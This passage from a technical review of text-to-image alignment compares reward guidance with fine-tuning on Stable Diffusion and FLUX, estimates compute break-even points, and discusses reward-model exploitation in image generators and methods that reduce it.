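| FLUX | Best of 20 | 0.311 | 1.12 | 0.267 | 300 |
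| FLUX | FreeDoM | 0.297 | 0.84 | 0.267 | 240 |
| FLUX | DyMO | 0.300 | 1.06 | 0.271 | 300 |
| FLUX | DanceGRPO | 0.353 | 1.14 | 0.234 | 15 |
| FLUX | MixGRPO | 0.346 | 1.24 | 0.250 | 15 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the better guidance method matched fine-tuning's score on the target reward and followed the prompts more closely, but sampling took 54 times as long. On FLUX, both guidance methods lowered the target reward, while fine-tuning raised it by about 0.04. Images from the fine-tuned models matched their prompts less well than unguided images did.

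When guidance lowers the reward it is meant to raise, that suggests poor settings more than a limit of the method, especially since NoiseTilt works on FLUX. Some other baselines also look like failed runs. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, AlignProp left HPSv2 at 0.250 and DAS reduced it to 0.239. The table is good evidence that older guidance methods don't transfer easily to FLUX, but weaker evidence of how they would perform after careful tuning.

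### When training pays for itself

Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation once, and guidance takes a little more for every image. The break-even number of images is

N = training time / (time per guided image − time per image from the trained model)

Xie and colleagues trained their method, HyperAlign, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 8 GPU-hours, which they equate with the time needed to generate 178 images with DyMO or 240 with FreeDoM. HyperAlign also needs 5 seconds per image, so it takes less total GPU time only after about 183 images compared with DyMO, or 250 compared with FreeDoM.

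MixGRPO takes longer to train. It used 9,600 prompts at about 150 seconds per iteration, which comes to about 400 GPU-hours if each GPU handles one prompt per iteration. That assumption is plausible because a group of 12 images, at the reported 9.3 seconds each, would take 112 of the 150 seconds. For NoiseTilt, the estimate below counts only a backward pass, at twice the generator's forward time, as extra time. The true extra time is therefore longer, and the break-even point is lower.

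| Trained model | Training, GPU-hours | Guidance method | Extra seconds per guided image | Break-even, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperAlign on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | DyMO | 157 | 183 |
| HyperAlign on FLUX | 12 | DyMO | 280 | 154 |
| MixGRPO on FLUX | about 400 | FreeDoM | 225 | about 6,400 |
| MixGRPO on FLUX | about 400 | NoiseTilt, 25 steps | about 19 | about 77,000 |

The MixGRPO rows are rough, because the timings come from different teams and possibly different GPUs, but they still show that the comparison depends heavily on the guidance method. A service that makes millions of images with one reward should fine-tune, whichever row applies. Someone who wants a few hundred images in the style of one painting should use guidance, because fine-tuning would require another training run for the next painting.

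Training times vary just as widely. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ouyang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists 4,800 GPU-hours for Diffusion-DPO on SDXL and 234 for SPO, two methods that train on human preferences. If guidance added 30 seconds per image, the training time would be recovered after 576,000 images for Diffusion-DPO and about 28,000 for SPO. Someone using a released model that is already fine-tuned has no training time to recover, so they save time from the first image.

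The formula assumes that both methods give equally good images, and it leaves out the time spent finding a guidance strength that works. It also treats the two as alternatives, although applying guidance to a model fine-tuned with MixGRPO gave the best scores in Hwang's test.

### Reward hacking during training

Fine-tuning avoids one weakness of guidance because DRaFT and GRPO compute the reward on finished images, whereas DPS computes it on blurry estimates, which the reward model never saw in training. But fine-tuning has thousands of updates in which to exploit flaws in the reward, and any exploit it learns stays in the weights. A pattern that falsely raises the reward for only one image helps little across many prompts, so training probably favours exploits that work almost everywhere, such as a style or a colour scheme.

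The results fit this account. Clark and colleagues saw DRaFT models improve at first, then collapse to very similar high-reward images. Xie and colleagues generated 50 images for each prompt with FLUX and found that the average perceptual distance between them fell from 0.538 for the original model to 0.466 for DanceGRPO and 0.390 for MixGRPO. They didn't measure this distance for guided images. Guidance can also reduce variety, as the Gaussian examples and the bird tests show, but each image starts again from the original model.

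Li and colleagues tested MixGRPO on rewards it was not trained on. Training on HPSv2.1 alone raised ImageReward from 1.09 to 1.40 but lowered CLIP similarity from 0.388 to 0.372. With DanceGRPO, CLIP similarity fell further, to 0.349. Adding CLIP similarity as a second training reward raised MixGRPO's score on it to 0.415, but HPSv2.1 then improved less. Li and colleagues present the broad gains as evidence against reward hacking, but acknowledge that reward hacking appears late in training when the reward model is too weak.

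The effect of fine-tuning on images depends on the reward. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* describes training Janus-Pro, which generates images as a sequence of tokens instead of by diffusion. Training on the preference model HPS produced saturated colours and busy backgrounds, while training on an object detector produced plain scenes with the requested objects in the middle. With every reward, the model also made structural errors such as duplicated limbs and bent tennis rackets.

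The reward models did not reliably penalize these errors. The researchers collected 202 pairs of images, one with visible structural errors and one without, and checked which image each reward model scored higher. HPS scored the sound image higher in 53% of pairs, ImageReward in 68%, and the aesthetic predictor in only 42%, which is worse than guessing. Guidance uses the same reward models, so only the denoiser can protect it against these errors.

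To address this, the paper uses a vision-language model with an automatically refined prompt to detect unrealistic artefacts in images. The model chose the image without artefacts in 80% of pairs. Adding the model to HPS training raised a realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered an aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

The usual safeguard, a KL penalty, seems mainly to delay the problem. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* compared training runs with and without the penalty at similar reward levels and found similar flaws in the images, though the penalised run took longer to reach that point. This is consistent with the tilted distribution. The penalty sets λ, which limits how far the model moves, but a flawed image still gains probability by the same factor, exp(λr), as a good image with the same reward.

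Training on several rewards worked better in that paper. With GenEval alone, the model soon dropped the backgrounds from its pictures. With HPS added, it kept the requested objects and produced fuller scenes again, although flaws still appeared if training went on long enough. The paper recommends stopping early.

### Making the gradient robust before training on it

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* changes the gradient itself. Its method, RSA-FT, starts from a measure of sharpness, which is how much the reward falls after a small change to the image in the worst direction. During DRaFT training on HPSv2, sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, both held-out rewards. The correlation alone doesn't establish a cause, because sharpness and image quality could each change with training time for separate reasons.

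RSA-FT then trains against small worst-case changes to both the images and the generator's weights. It computes the reward on a slightly altered, lower-scoring copy of each image. It also shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, computes the gradient there, and applies the resulting update to the original weights. Reward gains that depend on precise weight values disappear under this shift, so training is less likely to produce them.

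Ordinary DRaFT training raised HPSv2.1 while other rewards fell, but all the measured rewards rose with RSA-FT. Altering the images and shifting the weights each helped, and doing both helped most. RSA-FT also worked with AlignProp and on larger generators.

### Methods between the two

Several newer methods do some training but still adapt to each image. The simplest trains a small network to predict the guidance term. Ouyang and colleagues trained one for 92 GPU-hours to predict E[exp(λr) | x_t], the quantity inside the value function's logarithm. They also trained its gradient to point towards images people preferred, because ordinary reward gradients caused artefacts as guidance strength increased.

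They tested it on SDXL-Turbo, which can make an image in one step. PickScore rose from 22.14 to 23.08, about level with SPO's 23.06 on SDXL. These scores use a scale 100 times larger than the one in Hwang's table. DPS-style guidance reached only 22.34, less than the 22.64 the generator reached with a second unguided step. A single step is the hardest case for DPS, because its only clean-image estimate comes from pure noise.

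HyperAlign trains a network that takes the noisy sample, the noise level and the prompt, and outputs LoRA weights for the frozen generator's next step. Training backpropagates the reward of the clean-image estimate into this network, so sampling needs no reward model or backward pass. In the HPSv2 comparison, HyperAlign reached 0.296 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 5 seconds and 0.361 on FLUX in 20 seconds, the highest target reward on both. A version that saves compute by generating the weights only once per image scored 0.353 on FLUX.

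HyperAlign is as vulnerable to reward hacking as other trained methods. When Xie and colleagues trained it on HPSv2 alone, the target reward on Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose to 0.313, but CLIP similarity fell to 0.250 and PickScore dropped below that of the original model. The full method also trains on images that people preferred, which lowers the target reward somewhat but raises CLIP similarity to 0.285. On FLUX, its images were nearly as varied as the original model's, with an average distance of 0.497.

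Other methods use guidance-like estimates or search during training. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* fine-tunes the model with the gradient of a training-free value estimate and adds a KL penalty. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* searches for high-reward samples and trains the model to produce them directly. This method also works for discrete data and rewards without gradients.

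Weak-to-strong transfer, published in September 2026, reverses the direction and turns a fine-tuned model into guidance for another. Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, take a small model before and after reinforcement learning and use the difference to steer a larger model that never had that training. At each step, all three networks predict a velocity from the same noisy sample, and the sampler uses

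v_large + w (v_small, tuned − v_small, original)

For flow matching, the score is −(x_t + (1 − t)v) / t, so adding this velocity difference is the same as adding w times the difference between the small models' scores. If the small model reached its tilted distribution in training, that difference is the exact guidance term ∇V_t for the small model. It involves no clean-image estimate, reward gradient or Jensen gap.

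Three approximations remain. First, the small model's value function replaces the large model's, and the two models may predict different images from the same x_t. Second, multiplying the term by w isn't the same as multiplying the reward by w, which is also a problem for scaled classifier guidance. Third, reinforcement learning rarely reaches the optimum.

AlignGraft used a 2.5-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3.5 model trained on GenEval to raise the 8-billion-parameter version's GenEval score from 0.68 to 0.90, close to the small tuned model's 0.93. Accuracy on relative positions, which improved little under flow map guidance, rose from 0.28 to 0.91. GenEval was the training reward, so these aren't held-out results. With a small model trained on PickScore, the larger model's HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.307 to 0.336, slightly above the small tuned model's 0.332.

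Sampling needs two extra forward passes through the small model and no backward pass. If computation is proportional to parameter count, these passes add about 60% for Stable Diffusion 3.5, and 19% for a 14-billion-parameter video model guided by a pair of 1.3-billion-parameter models. The models must share a latent space, so a small Stable Diffusion model can't guide FLUX. A small model trained once can guide several larger models in the same family, which spreads the training computation over more images.

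Users can change the strength w for each image without retraining. *DeRaDiff* offers similar control with a single model by imitating different KL penalty strengths during sampling. Neither method removes the flaws of the original reward. In the AlignGraft tests, preference and GenEval scores peaked when w was between about 2 and 4, then fell as w increased further.
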